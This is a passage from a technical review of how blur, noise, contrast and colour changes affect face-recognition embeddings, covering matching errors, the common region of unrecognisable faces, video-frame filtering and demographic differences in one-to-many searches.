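Of the three kinds of blur, defocus reduced accuracy the most. With defocus blur, 17 of the 19 networks averaged between 82 and 90 percent, and the median network was 12 points less accurate than without it. Kang and colleagues write that most networks show negligible degradation under sensor corruptions, and give colour shift and defocus blur as examples. Their claim is true of colour shift but not of defocus blur.

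Accuracy on sharp photographs poorly predicts accuracy under defocus. FaceNet was the most accurate under defocus by 5 points, although it ranks 14th of the 19 models on clean photographs. AdaFace, the most accurate on clean photographs, ranked ninth under defocus.

The same networks coped well with pixelation but poorly with defocus, which may be because the defocus was stronger. If the crops were 112 pixels wide, even the mildest defocus blurred them more than the strongest pixelation did. The strongest pixelation averages blocks of about 4 by 4 pixels, which spreads light with a standard deviation of 1.2 pixels, compared with 1.5 pixels for the mildest defocus and 5 for the strongest. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels would leave only 15 percent of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, or about half the distance between the eyes.

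These averages can't be turned into flip thresholds. An average of about 89.6 percent, close to the median for contrast, could come from a network that was unaffected at four levels and at chance on the fifth, or from one that scored 10 points below its clean accuracy at every level. For most networks, defocus could have caused a 5-point loss at any radius from 3 to 10 pixels. The range is narrower for SphereFace, which must have lost at least 11 points by a radius of 8 pixels if its accuracy never rose as the blur grew and never dropped below 50 percent.

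Restoration helps with noise but not with blur. GFPGAN, CodeFormer and DiffBIR lowered accuracy on defocused photographs by an average of 1.3, 2.8 and 7.6 points respectively. GFPGAN's effect varied widely between recognition models, raising SphereFace's accuracy by 10.2 points and lowering AdaFace's by 10.6. A blurred photograph contains little fine detail, so the restoration programs have to generate more of it.

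### Noise before or after blur

A photograph taken indoors at night may be blurred, noisy and tinted at once. To imitate such a photograph, a tester must choose the order in which to apply these effects, and that order can determine whether the noise matters.

If blur follows the noise, each noise value becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. For independent noise, the standard deviation of this average is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a Gaussian blur at least about a pixel wide, that sum is close to 1/(4πs²), so the remaining noise is

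σ′ ≈ σ / (2s√π)

If the noise comes after the blur, it keeps its full strength. The table shows the difference for σ = 0.18.

| Blur width s | σ if blur follows the noise | σ if noise follows the blur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.051 | 0.18 |
| 2 pixels | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| 4 pixels | 0.013 | 0.18 |

Apart from clipping, the face comes out the same in both cases, because blurring a noisy photograph gives the same result as blurring the face and the noise separately and then adding them.

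In a camera, missed focus and movement blur the light before the sensor adds noise, so the blur does not weaken the noise. A program that smooths or shrinks a noisy photograph blurs the noise along with the picture. A test that adds noise and then blurs the image therefore imitates a smoothing filter, and would underestimate the effect of a badly focused camera in the dark.

The smaller σ′ doesn't fully determine how blurred noise affects the margin, because blurring also makes the noise in neighbouring pixels vary together. In the straight-line model, blurring the noise has the same effect on the margin as blurring the gradient instead. Suppose the woman's blurred photograph has a margin of 0.25 and a gradient of length 1.55 (invented values). Noise with σ = 0.18 added after the blur then flips her nearest identity in 18 percent of draws.

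If a blur of 2 pixels follows the noise, the flip rate depends on which patterns the network responds to, not only on σ′. If the gradient is spread evenly over coarse and fine patterns, blurring shrinks it about sevenfold, and only about one noise draw in ten billion flips the identity. If blurring halves the gradient, the flip rate is 3.7 percent. If the gradient consists only of broad patterns that survive the blur, the rate stays close to 18 percent.

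The order of adding noise and reducing contrast also matters. Reducing the contrast to 40 percent after adding noise with σ = 0.08 shrinks the noise to σ = 0.032, and the ratio of face to noise stays the same. The same noise added after the contrast reduction is as strong, relative to the face, as noise with σ = 0.20 in the original photograph. Greyscale conversion and blur, however, give the same result in either order, apart from rounding, so their order doesn't matter for the greyscale faces in Verma's experiment.

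### Additive and interacting effects

Two degradations have additive effects if together they lower the similarity by the sum of what each does alone. If the combined loss is larger or smaller than the sum, they interact. With y for the average similarity, the interaction is

I = y(both) − y(blur) − y(noise) + y(clean)

It is zero for additive effects and negative if the combination does extra damage.

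Suppose blur and noise each leave the woman's embedding with a similarity of 0.8 to its clean version. By the earlier calculation, each alone lowers her similarity to her gallery photograph to about 0.50. The effect of both together depends on the angle between the two pushes:

| How blur and noise combine | Similarity with both | Accepted at 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles to each other | 0.43 | Yes |
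| Additive losses | 0.37 | No |
| In the same direction | 0.34 | No |

Two degradations that push the embedding in unrelated directions do a little less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Exactly additive damage lies between the two geometric cases, and a measured interaction of zero doesn't show that the two degradations work independently inside the network.

The table also shows why testers should measure similarity as well as flips. When the losses are additive, neither degradation flips the decision alone, but the two together do. A tester who looked only at the decisions would conclude that the degradations interact, even though their similarity losses simply add.

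A factorial test would separate these cases by trying every strength of one degradation with every strength of the others. It might use four blur widths and four noise levels, each including zero, and three colour conditions, for 48 combinations. The tester would keep the order of the degradations and the match threshold fixed, compute the interaction for each combination, and estimate its uncertainty by resampling people. With 1,000 photographs and ten noise draws, the test would need at most 480,000 embeddings. At 8.9 milliseconds each, the time Deng and colleagues report for a 50-layer network, it would take about 71 minutes.

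No published study appears to have tested face-recognition embeddings on combinations of blur, colour changes and noise in a way that separates their effects. *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* varied each degradation separately, as did Kang and colleagues. Nakamura and Verma crossed blur with colour but left out noise. *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* increased blur and noise together, so its results don't distinguish the effect of one from the other.

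### Sunglasses with blur or low resolution

The best available test of additivity for faces combines blur with sunglasses rather than noise. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a commercial app to add dark sunglasses to 15,088 photographs taken in controlled conditions. Each person's most recent photograph served as the probe and the older ones as the gallery. They chose a blur width of 4.6 pixels and a resolution of 37 by 37 pixels because each lowered same-person scores about as much as the sunglasses did.

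They measured the damage with d′ (d-prime), the distance between two sets of scores in units of their typical spread:

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((v₁ + v₂)/2)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores for the original and the degraded probes, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. The next table compares the sum of the separate d′ values for same-person scores with the value measured for both changes together.

| Network and group | Sunglasses and blur: sum | Sunglasses and blur: measured | Sunglasses and low resolution: sum | Sunglasses and low resolution: measured |
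|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, women | 5.40 | 5.27 | 5.26 | 4.44 |
| ArcFace, men | 5.59 | 5.14 | 5.58 | 4.60 |
| AdaFace, women | 5.48 | 5.78 | 5.37 | 5.27 |
| AdaFace, men | 5.61 | 5.15 | 6.10 | 4.59 |

Tian and colleagues describe the effects as additive. This is fair for blur, where the measured values are 92 to 106 percent of the sum of the separate effects. It is less accurate for low resolution, where three of the four measured values are only 75 to 84 percent of the sum. The fourth, 5.27 for AdaFace and women, is probably a copying error, because both it and the accompanying value for different-person scores match the ArcFace values for sunglasses and blur to four decimal places.

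Additive d′ values don't guarantee additive losses of similarity. If a degradation spreads out the scores, d′ grows more slowly than the drop in the average score. The d′ for a combination can then be less than the sum of the separate d′ values, even though the drops in average score add up exactly.

The blur width is also hard to apply to other systems. In these tests, a width of 4.6 pixels did about as much harm as a resolution of 37 by 37, whereas *Rank-1 Identity Consensus* equates a width of 4 pixels with 18 by 18. If both comparisons are right, the images that Tian and colleagues blurred must have been about 2.4 times as wide as those used for the other comparison.

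Tian and colleagues found that adding sunglasses to every gallery photograph recovered about 38 percent of the lost accuracy without retraining. Sunglasses therefore seem to shift the embeddings of different photographs partly in the same direction. If blur does the same, tests like those of Kang and colleagues, which blur both photographs in a pair, would underestimate the damage from blurring only the probe.

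### Stacking degradations

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing noise, blur and colour changes together. They trained networks on images that each had one of six changes: low contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of two to six changes, including the same changes in different orders. One of their three datasets consisted of photographs of 388 people from FaceScrub.

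When images had a single change, the networks were almost as accurate as a network trained and tested on clean images. They were less accurate on every pair of changes, but still far above chance. With five or six changes, they rarely did better than chance, which is about 0.26 percent for 388 people.

This is an interaction by the definition above, applied to accuracy. Each change alone barely lowers accuracy, so if the effects were additive, the pairs would barely lower it either. However, the extra loss may come from unfamiliarity, because the networks had trained on each single change but never on a combination. An ordinary face-recognition network, which has trained on few heavily degraded photographs of any kind, might show a different interaction.

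The experiment also doesn't show how strong a change must be to flip the predicted identity, because Mason and colleagues kept each change at a fixed strength. Their networks classified each face as one of a fixed list of people instead of comparing embeddings.

To help a network handle combinations of changes, Mason and colleagues added a training loss that pulls together its representations of different versions of the same image. This helped only slightly. A network with a separate module to undo each change usually did better, although not for pairs of changes on FaceScrub. It also needed as input which changes were present, and a photograph from a camera doesn't come with that information.

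### Training on combinations

A more practical approach is to train on the combinations. *Towards Universal Representation Learning for Deep Face Recognition* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gave each training image a 30 percent chance each of blur, black blocks over parts of the face, and a turned head. If the three changes are independent, about 34 percent of the images stay unchanged, 44 percent get one change and 22 percent get two or three. The blur kernels were 3 to 11 pixels across, on faces cropped to about 100 pixels.

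Heavily altered images can disrupt training, because the network is trained to place a barely recognisable face as close to the person's centre as a sharp one. Shi and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed scale factor in the loss with a confidence that the network estimates for each image. Sharp images get a high confidence and largely determine where the centre lies. Shi and colleagues also split the embedding into 16 parts, each with its own confidence, and trained different parts to be robust to different changes.

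The table shows the effect on LFW and two harder tests, TinyFace (low-resolution faces) and IJB-S (faces from surveillance video). For TinyFace and IJB-S, the figures are the percentage of searches in which the right person ranked first.

| Training | LFW | TinyFace | IJB-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.75 | 46.75 | 37.14 |
| With random combinations | 99.70 | 55.26 | 51.27 |
| With combinations and confidence | 99.78 | 57.11 | 59.87 |
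| Complete method | 99.78 | 63.89 | 61.98 |
| Complete method without combinations | 99.68 | 35.05 | 50.00 |

The combinations raised accuracy by 8.5 points on TinyFace and 14.1 points on IJB-S, but had almost no effect on LFW. When Shi and colleagues left them out, the rest of the method did worse on TinyFace than the original network.

In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on 600,000 images and tested it on faces with artificial blur, covered areas and turned heads. As they added more kinds of change to the training data, the ordinary version got worse, while the version with confidence estimates and a split embedding got better. Random combinations alone may therefore be too hard for a small network to learn from. Neither experiment included noise or colour changes, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a photograph that is blurred, noisy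 and low in contrast.

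## Where degraded faces move in the embedding space

Heavy blur moves a face's embedding away from those of the same person and towards a region shared by other unrecognisable faces. Two badly degraded photographs of different people can therefore have similar embeddings, causing false matches as well as the expected false non-matches.

If degradation moved embeddings at random, it would cause almost no false matches. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at a right angle to any given person's embedding. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. Even the highest of 10,000 such similarities is typically about 0.17. As in the earlier normalisation example, a system would start rejecting the woman from the party long before another person became the nearest identity.

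If degradation moved a woman's embedding towards one particular person's, such as her sister's, her identity margin would shrink because her similarity to her own photographs would fall while her similarity to her sister's rose. Searches would keep returning the same wrong name. If all degraded faces moved towards a common region, the errors would depend on the gallery. With sharp gallery photographs, most errors would be failures to match the right person. A system that compares degraded photographs with each other would also match strangers.

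### A common region for unrecognisable faces

The main evidence that degraded faces move to a common region comes from *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021; published at WACV 2023). The researchers steadily degraded photographs of eight celebrities with blur, covered areas and other changes. On a t-SNE map, the embeddings left their eight separate clusters and gathered in one place, away from the centre of all the recognisable faces.

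In a larger test, Deng, Xiong and colleagues used a program to group embeddings by distance instead of relying on a map. They took 10,000 faces from DeepGlint, a training dataset, and corrupted a tenth of them with Gaussian blur, motion blur, lower resolution, rotation, skewing or covered areas. Ideally each group would contain the photographs of one person, but one group of unrecognisable faces was more than 100 times larger than any other. The same happened with WIDER FACE, a face-detection dataset that contains many naturally poor images. Its largest group mixed blurred, dark, covered and low-resolution faces, so the faces had not grouped together simply because they looked alike.

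Artificially corrupted and naturally degraded faces formed groups in almost the same part of the embedding space. The centre of the corrupted DeepGlint group had a similarity of 0.95 to the centre of the WIDER FACE group and 0.96 to the centre of the group from another detection dataset.

The corruptions did not include Gaussian noise or colour changes. Seo and colleagues' results suggest that the movement under heavy noise is also not random, because random movement could not have made their pairs of different people so similar.

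The training does not explicitly pull unrecognisable faces together, and the training data contains few of them. Averaging results over ten runs, Deng, Xiong and colleagues still saw the cluster appear early in training, though its centre moved considerably afterwards. They suspect that it arises in tasks with many similar categories, because they found comparable clusters in networks that recognise people by their bodies or match items of clothing. A simpler explanation, which they did not test, is that a very poor photograph activates few of the network's features. The output would then depend mostly on constants in the network's layers, which are the same for every face.

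### How two strangers come to match

A degraded embedding of length 1 can be split into a shared part and a remainder:

e = βu + r

Here u is the direction of the common region, β is the embedding's similarity to it, and r is the remainder, at a right angle to u. If the remainders for two different people are unrelated, the similarity between their embeddings is β². Seo and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.55 between noisy photographs of different people, which would make β about 0.74. The average for photographs of the same person was only 0.06 higher.

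In Deng, Xiong and colleagues' clusters of unrecognisable faces, the average cosine distance was between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the dataset. If this is the average over pairs of faces, their average cosine similarity was between 0.57 and 0.68. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.49 for two ordinary photographs of one person and 0.08 for strangers, using ArcFace on a set of frontal and profile faces. The embeddings of unrecognisable images of different people can thus be more similar than those of two ordinary photographs of the same person.

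A sharp gallery offers some protection, because recognisable faces are about as far from the common region as they are from each other. This fits the earlier finding that blurring only the probes lowered same-person scores but had little effect on different-person scores. But the nearest identity can still flip. When Tian and colleagues degraded only the probes, combinations of degradations sharply increased the share of searches in which someone else outranked the right person.

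Deng, Xiong and colleagues used the common region to decide which photographs to trust. Their recognisability score is one minus the similarity between an embedding and the centre of the region. If either photograph in a pair scores below 0.60, the system answers "unsure", which they counted as a non-match. On single images from IJB-C, this changed the false non-match rate as follows:

| False match rate | Without the score | With the score |
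|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.4% | 18.9% |
| 1 in a million | 69.8% | 38.2% |

Refusing to match unrecognisable photographs reduces false rejections by 58 percent at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. This happens because unrecognisable photographs of different people produce some of the highest different-person scores, which force the tester to set a high match threshold. Once the system refuses those pairs, a lower threshold gives the same false match rate, and many good same-person pairs that would have been rejected now pass. The benefit is small at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, where the threshold depends less on the few most similar pairs of strangers.

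The score also helps when a system averages several photographs of a person. Deng, Xiong and colleagues weighted each embedding by the square of its score and reported 24 percent fewer errors at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. In their tables, the reduction ranges from 11 percent for a strong network to 45 percent for a weaker one.

For the weaker network, subtracting the shared part βu from every embedding and averaging the remainders with equal weights lowered the false non-match rate from 11.4 to 6.4 percent, almost the same as the 6.3 percent from weighting. Removing one of the 512 directions prevented nearly half of the errors, which is good evidence that the shared direction was causing them.

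### Blur and the nearest wrong person

In *TransFIRA+*, Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026) measured how blur changes both parts of the identity margin. They applied Gaussian blur to all the images in IJB-C and computed embeddings with an ArcFace network. They compared each embedding with every person's centre, the average of that person's embeddings. The last column of the table is the mean similarity to the right person minus the mean margin.

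| Blur | Similarity to the right person | Identity margin | Similarity to the nearest wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.634 | 0.335 | 0.298 |
| Light | 0.634 | 0.334 | 0.299 |
| Moderate | 0.604 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Heavy | 0.487 | 0.083 | 0.403 |

Light blur changed the averages by less than 0.001. Heavy blur lowered the margin by 0.252, of which 0.147 came from lower similarity to the right person and 0.105 from higher similarity to the nearest wrong person. Random movement can't explain the higher similarity to the wrong person. It would have reduced all similarities by about the same proportion, so the similarity to the nearest wrong person would have fallen to about 0.23 instead of rising to 0.40.

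These averages are consistent with blurred faces moving towards a common region, but they would look the same if each face moved towards a different lookalike. Counting how often each wrong person is the nearest match would distinguish the two cases. If there is a common region, a few people whose centres lie close to it should be the nearest match for many of the blurred faces. Tu and colleagues don't report this count or specify whether the centres came from sharp or blurred images. If the centres were blurred too, similarity to wrong people would rise more than in a search with a sharp gallery. The paper also doesn't give the blur widths, so the table can't provide a flip threshold in pixels.

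The mean margin stays positive even under heavy blur, but many individual margins may be negative. If 70 of 100 photographs had a margin of 0.20 and the other 30 had −0.19, the mean would still be 0.083, but those 30 would be closest to the wrong person. Tu and colleagues don't publish the spread of the margins. If the margins were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, 29 percent would be negative under heavy blur and about 1 percent without blur.

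A poster for *TransFIRA*, the first version of the method, shows two images whose predicted identity flipped but whose embeddings moved in different ways. One has a similarity of 0.24 to the right person and 0.35 to the nearest wrong one, so a system with a match threshold of 0.30 would accept the wrong person. The embedding of the other has moved away from nearly everyone, with similarities of only 0.06 and 0.17, so the same system would return no match.

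In one example in *TransFIRA+*, light blur even raised a face's similarity to the right person, from 0.762 to 0.770, so a single face need not follow the smooth S-curve of the average. In *TransFIRA*, Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2025) suggest that slight blur hides distracting details or makes poor alignment matter less, but they did not test either explanation.

### Small changes in contrast, lighting and hue

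Small changes to a recognisable face may not move embeddings in a common direction. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) studied such changes with GAN-Control, a program that generates synthetic faces and can vary one attribute at a time. They created more than 120,000 images of 40 synthetic people, varying head angle, age, hair colour, lighting and expression. They also changed brightness, hue and image quality, using a combination of blur and contrast enhancement for the last.

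For each image, they found the direction v in which the embedding moves when an attribute changes slightly, and scaled v to length 1. They then compared the directions for nearby embeddings e and e′ of the same person:

E = average of [1 − v(e) · v(e′)]

They call E the invariance energy. It is 0 if an attribute moves all the embeddings in the same direction and 1 if the directions are at right angles on average. They suggest that a network learns to ignore an attribute by folding the embedding space irregularly, like a crumpled sheet of paper, so that neighbouring embeddings move in different directions. A high E would then mean that the network is largely invariant to the attribute.

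FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace all had their highest E values for contrast and lighting and their lowest for head angle and age. FaceNet had lower values than the other two for every attribute, which suggests that it is more sensitive to all of them. AdaFace was slightly more sensitive than ArcFace to hue and hair colour. To check the measure, Leroy and colleagues fine-tuned ArcFace and AdaFace on faces that varied in only one attribute. For each attribute, E was highest in the version trained on that attribute.

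However, E measures only the direction of movement, not its size. A contrast change that moved every embedding 40 degrees in random directions would get a higher E than one that moved them all 1 degree in the same direction. Invariance in this sense is therefore compatible with the large losses of accuracy that Kang and colleagues found at very low contrast. The results suggest that slight contrast changes move embeddings more randomly than turning the head does, but they don't show how strong a change must be before embeddings start moving towards a common region.

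Leroy and colleagues also studied how the embeddings of different people are arranged, using photographs of 1,965 celebrities and 40 attributes such as baldness and smiling. Traits that stay the same across a person's photographs had the most influence on the distances between people. Men and women, for example, occupied largely separate areas on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. If a degraded face moves only a short way, the nearest wrong person is therefore likely to share some of these traits.

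### The length of an embedding

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, but length may reflect the quality of the photograph. According to *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition* (2024), Ranjan and colleagues were the first to report this relationship. MagFace, a later method, trains the network to give better photographs longer embeddings, and AdaFace uses length to estimate quality during training.

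Embedding length isn't reliable enough to serve as a quality score on its own. In *FunFace*, Babnik, Boutros and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of AdaFace embeddings with three estimates of how useful a photograph is for recognition, using XQLFW, a version of LFW with large differences in image quality. Length rose with usefulness among the less useful photographs but fell as usefulness increased among the more useful ones, so a good photograph and a mediocre one can have embeddings of the same length. In *Learning to Attract and Repel*, Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst (2026) warn that blur, covered areas and lighting can lengthen an embedding, which gives some unidentifiable faces a high quality score.

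In principle, degradation could shorten an embedding by weakening the features that identify the person, or lengthen it by adding a component at a right angle to the original. In the earlier example, noise added such a component and made the embedding 1.64 times as long.

How well embedding length measures image quality also depends on the images. Tu and colleagues compared MagFace's quality score, which is based on length, with each image's similarity to the correct person in an ArcFace network. The rank correlation was 0.60 on IJB-C but only 0.05 on BRIAR, a collection of long-range surveillance video. Most BRIAR frames are degraded, which leaves few good images for the score to separate from bad ones. MagFace is also a different network from the ArcFace one used to measure similarity, and a face that is difficult for one network may be easy for another.

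### Filtering and weighting video frames

Surveillance systems often average the embeddings of many video frames into a single template. Random movement largely cancels out, but movement towards a common region does not. Suppose that 20 of 100 frames point exactly towards the right person and 80 are unrecognisable. If the 80 point in random directions, the template has a similarity of 0.91 to the person. If they all point towards a common region at a right angle to the person, the similarity is only 0.24. In that second case, the templates of two strangers would have a similarity of 0.94 to each other.

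Tu and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the recognition network to predict an image's similarity to the right person and its identity margin from the image alone. These values have to be predicted because the person hasn't been identified yet. The system discards frames with a predicted margin of zero or less and weights the rest by their predicted similarity. The table shows the true accept rate, the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts, for ArcFace on BRIAR at a false match rate of one in a million.

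| Frames used | Weights | True accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | Equal | 0.085 |
| All | Predicted similarity | 0.269 |
| Predicted margin above zero | Equal | 0.570 |
| Predicted margin above zero | Predicted similarity | 0.598 |

Most of the gain came from discarding frames. A network trained on BRIAR improved less, from 0.750 to 0.889. On IJB-C, ArcFace improved from 0.788 to 0.872, about the same as with CR-FIQA, an existing quality score.

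The predictor must be trained on footage similar to what it will be used on. When Tu and colleagues trained it on web photographs, the true accept rate on BRIAR was 0.086, compared with 0.269 for weighting with a predictor trained on BRIAR. The predictor can also overestimate the margin. In the IJB-C blur test, the mean predicted margin under heavy blur was 0.255, three times the actual value, so a cutoff at zero would accept many images that are closest to the wrong person.

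Tu and colleagues don't report the share of face images that the filter discarded, but their results suggest that it removed every frame of some people. The rates without filtering are consistent with 260 same-person comparisons, but the filtered ArcFace rates are consistent with only 249. The other 11 were presumably dropped because they had no frames left to compare. Counting them as failures would lower the true accept rate from 0.598 to 0.573, which is still almost seven times the rate without filtering or weighting.

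They do report the drawback of filtering for a related system that identifies people mainly by their bodies in security video. With filtering, the share of correct matches that the system could score fell from 77.2 to 70.6 percent on one dataset and from 80.1 to 72.1 percent on another. On the second dataset, 19.1 percent of the rejected frames were closest to the right person. Weighting the frames without discarding any gave better overall rankings on the first dataset, but the difference on the second was too small to be conclusive.

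## Commercial services and searches with surveillance-quality images

When photographs are noisy, commercial face-recognition services fail mostly because they find no face, so they never compare embeddings. They detect far more blurred faces than noisy ones, but make more mistakes on the blurred faces. A one-to-many search always has a closest match in the gallery, and if the probe is blurred or very small, that match may be the wrong person.

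### Refusals and wrong answers

Kang and colleagues sent their corrupted LFW photographs to three Chinese services, run by Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business), iFLYTEK and Tencent. The results for Gaussian noise, apparently averaged over the five noise levels, were these:

| Service | Refused | Right among accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 90.0% | 99.2% | 10.0% |
| iFLYTEK | 71.8% | 91.7% | 25.9% |
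| Tencent | 48.9% | 95.9% | 49.1% |

The last column counts every refusal as a failure. Tencent was right 96 percent of the time when it gave an answer, so its 49.1 percent reflects refusals more than guessing. The samples it accepted were probably the less noisy ones. Aliyun accepted only 10 percent of all samples, half as many as a single noise level contributes, so its 99.2 percent accuracy on those may not reflect how well it handles heavy noise.

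Noise can stop the detector from finding a face before it is strong enough to change the predicted identity, because detection and recognition use different networks. The detector scores each region of the image for how much it resembles a face, and if no score is high enough, the embedding network receives no input. Kang and colleagues' open networks were run without this step and got between 73 and 93 percent of the noisy pairs right, so many of the faces the services rejected were probably still recognisable. The photographs' tight cropping can't explain the rejections, since all three services accepted every clean photograph.

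Subtracting the refusals and the right answers from 100 percent gives the share of all samples that received a wrong answer:

| Change | Aliyun refused | Aliyun wrong | iFLYTEK refused | iFLYTEK wrong | Tencent refused | Tencent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 90.0% | 0.1% | 71.8% | 2.4% | 48.9% | 2.1% |
| Defocus blur | 9.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
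| Low contrast | 35.0% | 0.1% | 17.9% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Hue shift | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Aliyun returned almost no answers for noisy photographs, so it gave fewer wrong answers on them than on clean ones. By contrast, iFLYTEK accepted nearly every face with defocus blur and got 11 percent of the samples wrong. Hue shifts barely affected the open networks' accuracy, but Aliyun refused 7.6 percent of the hue-shifted samples, so its detector seems to be more sensitive to colour than a typical embedding network.

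Kang and colleagues write that Tencent had the highest accuracy on accepted samples. Tencent ranked first only because they counted Aliyun's accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise as zero, although Aliyun had rejected all of those samples. Over the other 19 corruptions, Aliyun averaged 99.2 percent and Tencent 98.1 percent.

Refusing to identify a face is safer when there is an easy alternative. A phone can ask for a passcode, and a police force that gets no candidates doesn't question the wrong person. In Gaussian noise, Aliyun refused 41 percentage points more samples than Tencent and gave 2 points fewer wrong answers. Aliyun's higher refusal rate is better overall only if a wrong answer does more than about 21 times as much harm as a refusal. That may well be true of an arrest, but not of a payment that the customer can simply retry. If a camera at a shop entrance is meant to spot people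 on a watchlist, a refusal lets them in unnoticed.

### Blurred probes and the closest stranger

The services Kang and colleagues tested compared two photographs at a time. In a search, the right person has to match better than everyone else in the gallery. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* tested such searches with three networks (ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace) on 127,317 MORPH mugshots of 26,400 people. Each person's latest photograph served as the probe, and the older ones formed the gallery. The researchers blurred only the probes, with blur widths of 1 to 5 pixels.

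At a blur width of 5 pixels, correct matches scored so low that ArcFace ranked a stranger first for more than 1 percent of both African-American and Caucasian women. When the researchers instead shrank the probes from 224 by 224 to 28 by 28 pixels, the rate for women rose above 10 percent. They describe a point at which the search "breaks" and false identifications increase dramatically. If the blurred probes were also 224 pixels wide, a blur width of 5 pixels becomes 2.5 pixels in the 112-pixel crop, which leaves 15 percent of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels.

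Results from Tian and colleagues also suggest that searches fail abruptly. When they shrank their probes to 37 by 37 pixels, neither ArcFace nor AdaFace ranked a stranger first for anyone. With both sunglasses and a blur of 4.6 pixels, AdaFace ranked a stranger first for 4.5 percent of the women (about 26 of 575). Their gallery was much smaller than MORPH, so the two studies don't show exactly where searches start to fail.

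Clean mugshots produce too few errors for error rates to show which group's searches are closest to failing. The MORPH study therefore also measures differences between similarity scores. One of these is each probe's identity margin, which is calculated using the most similar gallery image of the same person.

The other measure compares the extremes of the own-identity and closest-stranger scores:

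Δ = (own-identity score that 0.1% of probes fall below) − (closest-stranger score that 0.1% of probes exceed)

Δ can be negative even when every search succeeds. If one woman scores 0.40 against herself and 0.30 against her closest stranger, and another scores 0.70 and 0.45, both come first in their own searches, even though the lowest own score (0.40) is below the highest stranger's score (0.45). Δ is also noisy, because a thousandth of 2,797 probes is about three people.

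A larger gallery is more likely to contain a stranger with a high score. Suppose strangers' similarities are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.07 (an invented value). The highest score is then typically 0.24 among 2,797 images and 0.37 among 12 million. A recent NIST test gallery contained 12 million people, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). If blur lowered the woman's similarity from 0.62 to 0.30, she would still usually come first in the small gallery but not in the large one. Real galleries also contain relatives and lookalikes, who raise the highest score further. Searches of a national database would therefore probably break down at a smaller blur width than searches of MORPH.

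### Differences by sex and race

To compare groups, the MORPH researchers gave each one the same number of people, 2,797, with one gallery image per person. They measured d′, the separation between the scores for a person's own identity and those for the closest stranger. With sharp probes and the ArcFace network, d′ was 9.55 for African-American men, 8.43 for Caucasian men, 6.84 for Caucasian women and 6.82 for African-American women. Before the group sizes and images per person were equalised, d′ differed by 0.35 between the two groups of women, compared with 0.02 afterwards, so most of the original gap came from the make-up of the galleries.

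When the probes were heavily blurred or very small, the gap between men and women was also far larger than the gap between African-Americans and Caucasians. *Impact of Blur and Resolution* doesn't establish why women's faces fail sooner, but their similarity scores on clean images already leave less room for a drop.

The groups rank differently in verification and in searches. In verification with one match threshold for everyone, African-American men had a higher false match rate than Caucasian men. In searches, they had the widest separation of all four groups between similarity to their own photographs and similarity to strangers. High similarity to strangers does less harm in a search if similarity to one's own photographs is also high, because the order of search results depends only on the difference. A system may therefore treat two groups alike at a border gate but differently in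 a criminal investigation.

The researchers also report that Δ ranks the groups in the same order with equal and unequal galleries. This is true for ArcFace, but with AdaFace and MagFace the two groups of women swap ranks. African-American women have the lowest Δ in the unequal galleries, and Caucasian women have the lowest in the equal ones. Δ depends on too few people to show which group of women is at greater risk.

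On another test set, however, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) found that networks recognised Caucasian faces most reliably and African faces least reliably in every setting tested (*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*). Training on low-resolution faces raised average accuracy but did not consistently narrow the gap.

### When the person is not in the gallery

All the MORPH probes showed people who were in the gallery. An investigator usually doesn't know whether the person in the probe is in the gallery, and if they aren't, every candidate is wrong, however sharp the image. A match threshold is the usual protection, but blur lowers the scores of correct matches towards those of strangers.

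*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs. If the candidate is the person in the probe, their other photographs should also rank near the top. A stranger may come first because of a similar beard, expression or lighting in one photograph, but their other photographs would then rank much lower.

For each probe, the researchers ran one search with the person's four older photographs in the gallery and one without them. They recorded the ranks of the top candidate's three other photographs and trained a small neural network to tell the two cases apart. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy on their second dataset, for women and men respectively, with a blur width of 5 pixels and a reduced size of 28 by 28.

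| Network | Original probes | Blurred | Reduced size | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 96.3 / 93.8 | 73.8 / 71.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 73.0 / 74.8 |
| ArcFace | 93.4 / 95.7 | 82.3 / 83.7 | 70.1 / 71.9 | 78.6 / 83.3 |
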